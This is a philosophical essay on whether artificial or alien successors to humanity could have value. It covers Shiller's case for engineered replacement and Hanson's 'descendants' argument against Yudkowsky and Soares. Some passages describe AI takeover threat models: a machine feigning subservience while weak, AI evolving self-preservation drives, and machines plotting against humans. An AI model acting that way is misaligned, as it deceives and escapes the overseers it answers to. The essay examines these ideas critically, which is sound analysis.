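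Some writers deny that feeling is necessary for moral importance. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) mentions cognitive sophistication and the satisfaction of desires as features that could matter without it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) grounds human dignity in the abilities to reason, to act morally and to pursue one's own vision of the good, rather than in "the qualities we share with shrimp". *On the moral patiency of non sentient beings part 1* treats agency as more basic than consciousness and also gives practical reasons for extending moral consideration to agents that feel nothing. Including them may prevent conflict and make cooperation easier, while excluding them could give people an excuse to exploit machines that do feel.

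The practical reasons support dealing fairly with such agents, but they don't show that a universe is better for containing them. For example, someone might keep her promises to a paperclip maximiser and still see no reason to build another.

The argument from personhood goes further, but it gives little reason to value the maximiser's life, since the maximiser has no interest in acting morally. It applies better to a society of unfeeling machines that reasoned about right and wrong, kept their commitments to one another and chose their own projects. A hedonist would find nothing of value in that society, while someone who values personhood for its own sake would think its members matter. That person would still need a further argument to show that the machines' lives go well for the machines themselves.

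### The Babyeaters and the Super Happy People

In *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a human starship meets two alien species. The opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, introduces crystalline creatures whom the humans call Babyeaters. A parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but one. The children have full-sized brains, can talk, and scream as they die. Their parents love them and regard the killing as a holy sacrifice. The Babyeaters have the technology to limit themselves to one birth each but choose not to use it.

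An expert on the ship explains how these morals evolved. The Babyeaters' ancestors kept all the tribe's young in one pen and couldn't feed them all. Each parent gained by adding more children, but the tribe raised more survivors if it killed most of them early. It therefore punished parents who spared their own children. Honour and friendship later grew from the same emotions. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

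The humans react with horror and growing fury on behalf of children who have never heard of human ethics. They treat the children as moral patients whose deaths matter, and nobody first asks whether the children share human values.

A total-welfare calculation supports their reaction. If each surviving adult has a life worth a units, and each eaten child has a short life that is bad by c units, the total for every hundred births is

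$$a - 99c$$

The sum is above zero only if an adult's life is more than 99 times as good as an eaten child's life is bad. The adults' approval of the practice affects the sum only through any satisfaction it gives them.

One crew member wonders whether the humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The expert warns that success might be a disaster, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves if they believed they had done something so terrible. Persuading these aliens to adopt a human standard could therefore leave them much worse off by that standard.

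The Super Happy People want to end suffering and would alter human minds to do it. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fiction wiki All The Tropes, notes that they have friends, create new things and explore, unlike the stock character who does nothing but stimulate their own pleasure centres. They came to the meeting place out of the same curiosity as the humans.

The aliens' lives seem to go well on all three theories. The humans object to the aliens' plan to change human minds, but that objection is hard to state in terms of welfare alone. A hedonist should welcome the change if it works. A desire theorist can point out that humans don't want it, but the altered humans might be delighted with the result.

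### Whether the fragility thesis survives the story

*Value is Fragile* claims that a future without human morals would be nearly worthless. A later reader objected that *Three Worlds Collide* contradicts this. In that story, neither alien species inherits anything from human morals, yet the humans don't regard the Babyeater children as they would heaps of pebbles.

The Super Happy People are a better counterexample than the Babyeaters because they seem to live well without human values. The Babyeaters alone don't prove the contradiction, since a being's interests can count even if its life is terrible, and a future full of misery may contain almost nothing of worth.

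Another reader replied that fiction is not evidence about real aliens, and a third read the two species as allegories of disagreement between humans. But in his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky says he wrote the story partly to illustrate points about "naturalistic metaethics". Readers can't learn from it what real aliens are like, but they can reasonably ask whether its moral judgements fit his theory.

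The objector agreed to set the story aside and discussed octopuses instead. He values octopus lives less than human lives but more than paperclips. Like Yudkowsky, he expects evolved species to feel something like pleasure and pain, and he adds that the values they would reach on reflection would not be random. Anyone who thinks such species count for nothing has to say where in human ancestry value first appeared, including whether *Homo erectus* counted, and whether chimpanzees count today.

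One participant said that if humans died out and intelligent octopuses built a civilisation with art, music and science, he would see nothing of value in it, because no humans would be there to value it. Another imagined a switch that would determine whether, after human extinction, the octopuses built their civilisation or no advanced civilisation ever arose again. He would choose the octopuses, and would give something up to do so. He noted that they might resemble us as much as our remote descendants would, in which case ancestry would be the only reason to care about them less.

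His example gives the welfare view only partial support, because his octopuses share some human values. He separated the question of whether we value another creature's welfare from the question of whether it shares our values. We could test the first question alone by imagining octopuses that live happy lives but have no interest in art or science.

The fragility thesis has several weaker versions. The objector suggested one, in which a future not shaped by human morals would seem arbitrary to us in ways we don't value, and more so if artificial minds shaped it than if evolved aliens did. Another would keep only the claim that *No Easy Eutopia* supports, under which such a future could miss most of the good that was possible and still contain a great deal. A third would apply only to rulers who give no weight to anyone's welfare, so it would rule out a good future under the paperclip maximiser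 but not under the octopuses.

None of these versions requires the future to inherit human morals in detail. Anyone who used them to argue against artificial successors would have to show that those successors would be more like paperclip maximisers than octopuses. The objector suggested that training a machine might resemble natural selection closely enough to give it some of the same features. We would have to study machines to find out whether it does, since we cannot learn this by reflecting on human values.

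### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

If welfare is what matters, other beings might make better use of the planet than humans do. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
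2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfil.
3. If one generation can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to itself, it should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Human lives are far from the best possible, and well-designed artificial lives could come much closer.
5. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could turn them into wellbeing more efficiently.
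6. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.
7. So, once such beings are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction and devote the resources to them.

Shiller calls step 3 the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it to a principle many people accept, that nobody should benefit themselves if future generations would lose far more as a result. His example is damaging the climate for profit.

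Climate policy also affects who is born. Someone born in a hotter century may exist only because of the policy that heated it, since her parents would not otherwise have met. If her life is worth living, the policy has not made her worse off. A duty not to harm the future must therefore concern the overall level of wellbeing, not the fate of particular people. Shiller thinks that if it is wrong to choose a lower level over a higher one, there must be a similar reason to choose the higher one. He adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the far future. If only the bad effects counted, they could rule out policies that do much more good than harm.

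The argument relies on impartial concern for welfare, on which a gain in wellbeing is equally important whoever enjoys it. A woman might think she owes a decent world to the children people will have anyway, but nothing to machines that will exist only if someone builds them. Shiller would count her preference for human successors as a bias towards her own species.

Step 5 makes the same assumption. If artificial lives were twice as good as human lives and took a tenth of the resources to sustain, the same resources would produce 20 times as much welfare. But if only total welfare mattered, lives half as good as ours that took a tenth of the resources would also be preferable, because they would produce five times as much welfare. Shiller avoids that result by requiring the replacements to have significantly better lives than humans.

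Shiller also limits what his conclusion permits. Nobody may force replacement on people who don't want it, and nobody needs to commit suicide. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. People might have a right to go on having natural children. He claims only that replacement would be the "good and decent" choice, and leaves open whether it is a duty.

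He considers three objections:

- Hardship may give life depth. Shiller answers that designers could include as much hardship as was good for their creations, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount already.
- Medicine might perfect humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that evolution never made easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of land.
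- Humanity adds to the world's diversity. Artificial beings could be far more varied, in his view, and a few small human communities could survive for diversity's sake.

The beings Shiller imagines replacing us are less alien than his conclusion suggests. They are caring, loyal and wise, and they fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. They have values like ours despite their unfamiliar bodies, so his illustration doesn't show that beings with alien values would do just as well. His premises would still allow beings with alien values if they fared better. But in his reply about hardship, he grants that a life could be happy and still meaningless, which a strict hedonist would deny.

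Shiller says readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that anyone could know they existed. He finds this reasonable but risky, because better science might remove the doubt and leave the moral question unanswered. They could also deny that people owe much to future generations, a view he considers extreme, or hold that nothing can replace human value.

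Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a position close to the last of these. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that people should preserve humanity from extinction. They consider successors mainly as a way to pass on that value if extinction threatens. But Shiller's creations would also be sentient, conscious and rational, so these features cannot explain why humans should come first. Lavazza and Vilaça need the further claim that nobody may sacrifice beings who already have such value in order to create more of it elsewhere.

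### What a worthy successor would need

Scott Alexander compares two futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy with recognisable hopes, political quarrels and monuments to past heroes. They still make art, though it is as far beyond us as Joyce's *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and spreads as a cloud of tiny machines. Alexander expects something in between, and would judge it by whether it contained consciousness, distinct individuals, art, science, philosophy and curiosity.

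He doesn't assume that intelligence brings all of these with it. Consciousness might accompany only a few kinds of information processing. A million copies of one program might work more like a hive mind than a nation. A paperclip maximiser would still study physics to build better machines, but music may be a by-product of how the human brain works, and an agent designed solely for one goal could easily lack it.

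Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an artificial intelligence so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports his talk at a New York symposium on the idea. He described humanity as a torch that carries the "flame of consciousness", meaning the capacity for experience and moral value. He suggested that people should let artificial minds carry the flame if they could take it further, with kinds of bliss and value that humans could never imagine.

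A successor's word isn't enough to show that something is a new, unimaginable kind of value, since a successor could say the same of paperclips. Bliss is a safer criterion, since humans know from their own lives why it might be good. The writer in Vox objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This counts against a universe with nobody in it, but it doesn't by itself favour humans over conscious successors, whose lives would also be valuable to someone.

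Faggella asks guests on his podcast, The Trajectory, what a successor to humans would need. The cosmologist Martin Rees would have humans step aside for conscious machines (*Martin Rees*). Robin Hanson requires that a successor be adaptive (*Robin Hanson*). Joe Carlsmith's answer is a wiser civilisation that uses artificial intelligence (*Joe Carlsmith*).

An essay in Berfrois proposes a "Shakespeare test", which a future civilisation passes if it can still appreciate Shakespeare's plays. To pass, its people would need to understand parents and children, lovers and enemies. Alexander's robots could fail this test and still make magnificent art of their own.

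We can test whether something is necessary for anything to have value, or is only a human preference, by removing it, leaving everything else in place, and asking whether anything that remains could be good for anyone.

| Requirement | What could still be good without it | Would a paperclip maximiser have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Nothing, for a hedonist; successful agency, for some others | Not in the usual example |
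| Distinct individuals | The happiness or knowledge of one vast mind | Perhaps as separate control centres |
| Science | Pleasure, love and play | Yes, as a means |
| Curiosity for its own sake | Pleasure, love and play | No |
| Art and philosophy | Pleasure, love and discovery | No |
| Adaptiveness | A happy civilisation that died out early | Yes |
| Appreciation of Shakespeare | Unfamiliar kinds of love and art | No |

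Consciousness is the strongest candidate for something all value requires, though people who value agency without feeling would disagree. Friendship and justice require distinct individuals, but some other goods don't. Art, philosophy and curiosity may make lives much better, and an objective-list theorist can argue that they are good for any being capable of them, but would have to defend that claim without relying on how much humans enjoy them. Appreciation of Shakespeare is the clearest example of a human preference in the table.

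### The thinnest standard that excludes paperclips

Some standards of value are so loose that almost anything meets them. A comment under *Alignment and succession* warns against measuring value by entropy, complexity or a formal definition of intelligence, since by some such measures the best possible universe would be a uniform cloud of gas or a giant table of random numbers. The satisfaction of any goal also fails as a standard, and so does adaptiveness, because a paperclip maximiser might survive better than anything else.

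Requiring only consciousness rules out the usual paperclip maximiser, which is unconscious, but allows a universe of conscious misery. A slightly stricter standard requires conscious beings whose lives feel good to them on balance. It doesn't require friendship, art or human ancestry, and nobody in the future has to believe in it. The basking species and the Super Happy People both meet this standard.

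A paperclip maximiser that took conscious delight in every paperclip would have a good life if conscious pleasure were enough. A hedonist should accept this, and might add that a universe full of joy is not the worthless one in the original example. Anyone who still thinks it a waste must care about what the joy is for, and will need a standard that also includes something like knowledge or friendship. They will then have to show that these are good for paperclip makers and not just valued by humans.

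The thin standard is also hard to apply. In the discussion under *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, the commenter who rejects likeness to humans as a measure of value still accepts it as evidence. People infer that stimulating a rat's brain can please the rat because the chemical changes match those in a happy human brain and the rat tries to get more. Observers of a machine without such chemistry would have only its behaviour to go on, and a paperclip maximiser that feels nothing also tries to get more paperclips.

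## Hanson's argument that all descendants become alien

Doubt about whether machines feel anything makes people cautious about leaving the future to them. Hanson thinks people apply such caution unevenly. Their human descendants will also end up with strange values, and nobody asks those descendants to prove that their lives will be worthwhile before letting them exist. He has made this case in many essays and conversations. Put together, it looks like this:

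1. Selection and culture change every line of descent, so distant human descendants will have values we would find alien.
2. Artificial minds would be no stranger to us than those descendants.
3. We don't think the strangeness of human descendants entitles us to prevent them or to control what they become.
4. Artificial minds are our descendants too.
5. So their strangeness alone gives us no reason to refuse them.

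Someone could accept Hanson's argument and still oppose a machine that was likely to kill its makers, because the objection to killing doesn't depend on how alien the machine is.

### Change that would happen anyway

In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says values have changed on almost every subject people care about, including gender, family, work and religion. He thinks farming pushed people away from the values of foragers, and that wealth has let them drift partly back over the last few centuries. They still accept hierarchy at work, as farmers did, but outside work they travel, make art and expect an equal say, more like foragers. Hanson thinks such changes happen mostly because people adapt to new circumstances, and that argument is a weak cause.

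Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggests to Hanson that people may have changed their means while keeping core values such as happiness. He replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that nobody can reliably tell their own means from their ends. A trader may not know whether she wants profits so that people will like her or wants people to like her so that she can make profits.

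He also points out that we can describe what we value at different levels of abstraction. A music lover might not mind if one song disappeared, as long as people still liked hip hop. She might accept the loss of hip hop if people still liked music, or even the loss of music if they enjoyed something else that was complex and took skill. Hanson knows of no principle for deciding at which level to stop, and his first premise depends on that choice. Our great-grandchildren will be alien to us if we judge them by their songs, but perhaps no human generation has ever been alien to another if we judge by whether they enjoy skilled and complex things. Grace can't say where she would stop either, but she is fairly sure that a world where nothing happens except a number growing in a ledger would lack whatever she cares about.

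Mowshowitz doubts that human values have changed very much. He would be mostly content with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, and he says the same of most past cultures. He attributes this to how human bodies and brains work. That would keep future values from becoming alien only while bodies and brains stay roughly as they are, and Hanson expects even digital copies of human minds to evolve. History therefore gives Hanson's premise limited support. It shows that culture can change a great deal within one species, but all past cultures had nearly the same biology.

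### Rivals and descendants

Hanson's fourth premise relies on his broad definition of "descendant". That definition rests on a theory of selection in which a lineage can spread by lasting a long time, by making existing things more like itself, or by producing new things. A woman who persuades her neighbour to copy her way of farming gains a cultural descendant, although she passes on no DNA.

In his Quillette article, Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. He says most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People are now training machines to express awe, laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and he expects those machines to pass these traits on to the machines they help build.

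Hanson claims in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures have robust habits of being wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and of indulging their descendants, even very different ones. This is because food taken by a rival is lost to a creature's line, whereas food taken by its children helps continue that line. Hanson thinks people who fear future artificial minds as they would fear alien invaders are mistakenly treating descendants as rivals.

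Hanson's main analogy is to the argument that nobody should ever leave Earth, because space is so large that settlers would eventually outnumber the people who stayed and might kill them. He thinks this argument is a mistake while everyone still lives on Earth. The settlers would carry on the lines of people alive now, so keeping everyone at home would not help those lines spread. In the conversation with Mowshowitz, he calls groups like "Earth people" infertile factions, meaning that supporting them does not spread the supporter's own genes or ideas. He counts a person's own generation as another infertile faction, and compares "biological minds" to these factions.

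Mowshowitz answers that space settlers might come back more powerful but having given up music and art. He would object to losing the things he cares about, though not to the settlers living in space, and he thinks being biological is a fairly good sign that a mind will keep those things. Hanson expects artificial minds to keep them too, along with our quarrels. He predicts that these minds will still argue sincerely about Plato and Aristotle.

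Even if Hanson is right about how selection works, his theory doesn't show that anyone ought to have the habits that tend to spread. He says people often don't know what they want, so when a theory predicts that they will want something, and they do, they have some reason to stand by the desire. This could support a mother's love for her children. It does little to support attachment to artificial minds, because many people feel no such attachment, and a failed prediction gives them no reason to acquire it. People who use contraception also fail to do what would spread their genes, and few would call that a moral error.

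Hanson thinks descendants are more worth indulging when they inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants, and are more likely to reproduce widely. An artificial mind that wiped out humanity would do as much harm to our other descendants as anything could. One that kept our languages and markets but had no love or curiosity would inherit only some of our features. So calling artificial minds our descendants tells us little about whether to indulge them until we know what they will inherit and how they will treat everyone else.

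Descendants can also become rivals. Hanson grants that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense for each to promote their own side. A machine finished next year will live alongside the people who built it. Anyone who foresees a conflict with it has a reason to be wary before it exists, just as a king might worry about an ambitious son who is not yet born. Hanson allows that people whose own descendants would do badly in space may be somewhat hostile to settlers. Parents whose children will have to compete with machines could claim the same exception.

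### What selection would make descendants want

Hanson also predicts what distant descendants will care about. According to *On Evolved Values*, selection favours creatures whose behaviour leaves the most descendants in the long run. In the environment where they evolved, such creatures act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans don't think of themselves that way. They have a tangle of habits and desires, which Yudkowsky's "thousand shards" account also describes.

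Hanson expects further selection to replace our many specific desires with something simpler. A fixed taste for sugar leads people astray when sweets become cheap, but a creature that knows it wants descendants can work out what to do in any new situation. He therefore predicts that, after enough selection in varied surroundings, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

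Hanson thinks his argument applies to biological and artificial descendants alike, whatever their society looks like. If crowds punished anyone who broke their norms, selection would favour those who pleased the crowd. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over it. In both cases, he says, people would conform as a way of getting more descendants.

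A simple calculation shows how a small advantage could have this effect. Suppose 99 percent of a population puts some of its effort into music, while the other 1 percent puts that effort into reproduction and so grows 2 percent more per generation. After n generations, the ratio of the second group to the first is

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.02^{\,n}$$

The groups are equal in size after about 232 generations, or about 5,800 years at 25 years per generation. After another 232 generations, the music lovers are down to 1 percent. If artificial minds copied themselves once a month, the groups would become equal in about 19 years. These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the advantage is inherited and lasts. Music might also have benefits that offset its disadvantage. Hanson tells Mowshowitz that a lot of play is necessary for work, because people have to experiment and explore.

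The same logic applies to generosity. Someone who builds a useful bridge and has fewer descendants as a result helps people now but, in Hanson's view, makes such acts rarer later. He asks whether civilisation is better off with more generous acts today and fewer in the future. It might be, since an invention can keep helping people long after the inventor's line has died out.

Hanson thinks we could avoid this outcome only by stopping evolution or slowing it drastically. That would take a strong government over all of civilisation, and would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He also thinks a society that clung to its old values in a changing universe would risk slowly rotting, and he considers these drawbacks too great. In a later note to the essay, he allows that maximising reproduction might also happen to serve other values in some stable arrangement, though that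 arrangement could be hard to maintain.

Human control over how AI systems reproduce may be another way to slow the process. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich discuss a related claim by Dan Hendrycks that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. In a passage quoted by a reader of Hanson's work, Maarten Boudry compares AI systems to dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, as evolution requires, but their breeders select against aggression. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

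This is a good reply while people keep that control, but it mostly doesn't answer Hanson's long-run forecast. He could also say that a clever machine would please its breeders only as a means, just as it would please a crowd or a government. Dogs don't seem to be friendly for strategic reasons, but they can't form the abstract aim of having descendants, and a mind that can form that aim might or might not adopt it.

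If the forecast is right, our distant descendants will resemble a paperclip maximiser that makes descendants instead of paperclips. Hanson expects their world to be much more varied than this comparison suggests. Earth's sunlight and nutrients support many kinds of organism, though someone who knew only about those resources might have predicted a single best one. He thinks a larger economy would likewise have room for more kinds of agents and more inherited customs. But beings that live in many different ways could still have one ultimate aim. They might, for example, form friendships but value friends only for their help in reproducing.

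The forecast strengthens Hanson's claim that human descendants will be as alien as machines, but it also makes his third premise harder to accept. People are relaxed about their descendants' strangeness partly because they imagine odd clothes and unfamiliar music. If they were told that their distant descendants would love one another only as a means to having more children, many would want to prevent it.

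### The charge of proving too much

Hanson used the comparison between human and artificial descendants to object to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the day they published it in September 2025. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) attributes two main arguments to them. One is that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances, so we can't predict what powerful AI systems will want, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. The other is that minds with joy, or anything else of value, are rare and so unlikely to result from any particular process of training or selection.

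Hanson replies that neither argument is specific to machines, because selection and culture will also shape human descendants in circumstances unlike today's. He asks readers to divide all changed future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". By the book's reasoning, we can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be much stronger, so they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. But by the same reasoning, "we" will have changed too and will have no joy either, so it is hard to see why anyone should care which side wins.

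An argument proves too much if its reasoning would also establish something we have good grounds to reject. This kind of objection shows that the argument is flawed but doesn't identify the flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer by pointing to a relevant difference between machines and human descendants, or by accepting that the conclusion applies to both.

Hanson names three claims in the book that he thinks people can reasonably doubt. The first is that joy is very rare. He suspects it is common, but gives no evidence in the review. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine could feel joy if people carefully built it to, but they expect nobody to do so. In his conversation with Grace, Hanson suggests that customers might pay for such machines. He thinks they would want artificial companions that at least seem conscious, and that the easiest way to make a machine seem conscious might be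 to make it conscious. He guesses that people would pay at least 5 percent more for an assistant or a cook with real experiences. Grace thinks they might prefer one without. Even if Hanson is right about what customers want, they can see only how a machine behaves, so they might end up paying for machines that only appear to feel joy.

The second claim is that no one can predict from a mind's training what it will want later. Readers argued about this when a forum reposted the review in January 2026. Falk Lieder thought someone could have predicted the human taste for ice cream and sucralose. Any creature with limited brainpower needs simple detectors for things that help it survive, such as the sweetness of ripe fruit, and those detectors will sometimes respond to new things that resemble the old ones. He suggested that engineers could predict similar mistakes in AI systems and prevent some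 of them.

Erich Grunewald replied that this works for sweeteners but not for poetry, chess, monasticism or the peacock's tail, which nobody could have derived from natural selection. Both could be right, since someone might foresee that minds will respond to imitations of what they evolved to seek without foreseeing monasticism.

Hanson states the book's claim more strongly than its argument requires. The book makes many broad predictions, including that AI systems won't want a world of flourishing people. Its argument needs only the claim that developers can't control the details well enough. Hanson has answered that if people could predict the broad features of a machine's values, they could build machines with broad features they liked. That may be enough if a rough likeness to human values is worth a great deal, but it won't be if value is so fragile that nearly all of it depends on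 exact details.

The third claim is that people can influence an AI system only early on. Hanson thinks people might instead have a long period in which to respond to what systems do and reward what they like. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a machine might act subservient while it is weak, then invent its own strange version of subservience once it has the power. Rewards would still shape its behaviour during Hanson's long period, but people might not learn from this what it would do when nobody could reward or punish it. Parents have a similar problem, although grown children rarely become so powerful that nobody can restrain them.

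One commenter under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* compared values to the design of an engine. Most ways of putting iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but a competent engineer can change the design on purpose without ruining it. In the same way, the commenter argued, beings who love fun can deliberately make other beings who love fun. Hanson, who addressed the commenter as an author of the book, pointed out that the book doesn't discuss such knowledgeable changes. He asked whether they were supposed to be easier to make in human descendants than in artificial ones.

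The engine comparison explains why change need not destroy value, but it doesn't show that value is especially safe with human descendants. If Hanson is right that arguments have little to do with how cultures change, then nobody is directing changes in human values as an engineer would, either. The commenter's reasoning would then imply that undirected human change is dangerous too.

### Faster, larger and less welcome

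The most common reply to Hanson's comparison is that AI will bring much faster change. Scott Aaronson, who works on quantum computing, tells Hanson that people would accept a 1 percent change per generation, even if the eventual result was very different, but would fear a sudden takeover. One reason is that they would have much less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

Hanson cares about how much happens to the creatures involved and sees no reason to care about clock time. In the conversation with Mowshowitz, he says the economy now doubles about every 15 years. By his figures, doubling took about 1,000 years a few centuries ago and about 250,000 years 20,000 years ago. He thinks people could still adapt if the economy doubled every year. If values change by about the same amount with each doubling, ten doublings would change them by about the same amount in any of these periods.

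| Period | Time for the economy to double | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years ago | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| A few hundred years ago | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Today | 15 years | 150 years |
| Hanson's faster economy | 1 year | 10 years |

Anyone who cares only about what the future finally contains has reason to agree with Hanson that the last column doesn't matter. But it may matter to the people who live through the change. If the economy doubled every year, someone who lived for 80 years would see 80 doublings, which would take 1,200 years at today's rate. She would share the world with beings whose values were as far from hers as those of people 1,200 years ahead would otherwise have been, and who might be much stronger than she was. Speed therefore affects whether living people are safe and how much time they have to notice a mistake, even if it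 doesn't affect whether the distant future is good.

Others say that artificial minds can change further than human ones. Grace suggests to Hanson that a machine could have any values at all, while biology keeps humans within limits. Hanson replies that culture makes humans very pliable. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat culture as minor compared with DNA, and so give little weight to the changes ahead for humans. He also complains to Aaronson that people unfairly compare the strangest machines of the very far future with today's humans, when they should compare near-term machines with near-term humans, or distant machines with distant humans.

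Hanson is right that we should compare machines and human descendants at the same date, but that doesn't guarantee that their values will be equally far from ours. Near-term machines start close to us only if training gives them our values and not just our habits of speech. Hanson argues that we make children share our values by pressing them to act as if they did, and that the same method should work on machines. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that machines will have values similar to ours because people will train them to fit into a human economy. Children, unlike machines, have human brains before anyone teaches them anything. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting people from murder and theft will still work if machines hold most of the hard power.

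A reader of Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson on that last point. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. Artificial minds might be just as divided. A machine that plotted against humans would have to tell others about the plan, and any of them could expose it. This is a reason to doubt stories in which all machines act together, but it is less reassuring about what a world of divided machines would value.

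Another reply is that people would, after reflection, endorse most human changes but not what machines might become. Mowshowitz thinks, for example, that ancient people brought to the present would come to approve of the end of slavery. Aaronson mentions a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the modern world and quickly accepts that women are men's intellectual equals. Aaronson finds that speed implausible but thinks a decade might be enough. Hanson notes that many people expect only human minds to converge like this, but he answers that early artificial minds will start from roughly where we are now, so if that starting point leads to agreement, they might reach it too. It is a separate question whether approval after reflection is enough to tell good changes from bad ones.

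### If human descendants need steering too

Hanson says that people who fear AI more than future humans are "othering" the machines, treating them as outsiders for no good reason. Carlsmith reads this as an argument from elimination. People justify the extra fear by saying that machines are more likely to murder us and to create a future without value. If neither claim is true, the extra fear must be prejudice in favour of our own group.

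Carlsmith replies that some differences matter morally. It is acceptable to own a laptop but not a person, and any defence of that rule has to rely on differences between laptops and people. People who oppose racism usually appeal to something that all humans share, so they still need an account of who shares it.

In his more important reply, Carlsmith supposes that Hanson is right that human values would drift even without AI until our descendants were like paperclip maximisers to us. He also supposes that their world would seem worthless to us even after full reflection. Hanson takes it as given that we accept human descendants and concludes that we should accept artificial ones too. Carlsmith points out that someone who wants the future to have value could draw the opposite conclusion and try to control both more.

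Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that our ancestors didn't control us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He would instead ask whether the ancient Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more Greek. Aristotle might have agreed with the case against slavery if he had heard it. In that case, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standard.

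Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he denies that reasoning drove the change. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by our values even after reflection, and that we should control our descendants as little as the Greeks controlled theirs. Carlsmith observes that this sounds likely to produce a future that would horrify us after reflection.

Carlsmith also rejects Hanson's talk of brainwashing, at least for people who don't exist yet. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith notes that training present-day AI systems is different, since it changes a system that already exists. He feels uneasy about choosing who will exist even in the boulder case, and it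 would take a separate argument to settle whether such choices wrong later generations.

Carlsmith's reply succeeds against Hanson's inference. If human and artificial descendants are equally alien, we should treat them alike in that respect, but it doesn't follow that we should leave them both alone. Someone who judges every future by our present standard, including what we would accept on reflection, can consistently want to guide both.

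With this answer, she gives up the claim that AI poses a special problem of values, and has to defend control over her own great-grandchildren as well as over machines. Hanson warns against such control, and he argues that the original argument must have gone wrong because it leads there. Anyone who finds it absurd to control human descendants on this scale will still agree with him. As Carlsmith argues in his next essay, the case for control is also hard to confine to distant descendants, because other people alive today may have slightly different values too.

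Carlsmith says steering the future need not mean locking in today's values, since people can leave room for progress they would endorse. Hanson doubts that such milder forms of steering would last. He tells Grace that delaying change to gain more control is unlikely to matter in the long run. He tells Mowshowitz that using any knowledge of how to manage our evolution would require some form of global government, which he thinks has "enormous perils". He expects a civilisation that controlled its descendants to stay in the solar system and slowly decay, while one that let them change could fill the nearest million galaxies.

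If Hanson is right about that choice, the case for steering depends on how little value the uncontrolled future would contain. Suppose, generously, that the controlled civilisation fills one galaxy with everything we value. If value adds up linearly, the million strange galaxies would still be better if they contained, on average, more than a millionth as much value each. A future with "almost nothing of worth" might contain that much. If total value is bounded, one good galaxy could already be close to the maximum, and control would look much better. Carlsmith could also reject the choice, since his argument doesn't require people to stay at home.

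One participant in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks the disagreement is basically about values. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what is good before doing anything irreversible. The participant thinks Hanson would agree that this period would probably produce a better future by present values, but that he doesn't want the future to go well by anything like those values. If that is right, Carlsmith's reply doesn't answer Hanson's own position, because Hanson isn't trying to preserve what the reply is meant to protect. It still applies to readers who share Yudkowsky's standard and hoped Hanson had given them a reason to worry less.

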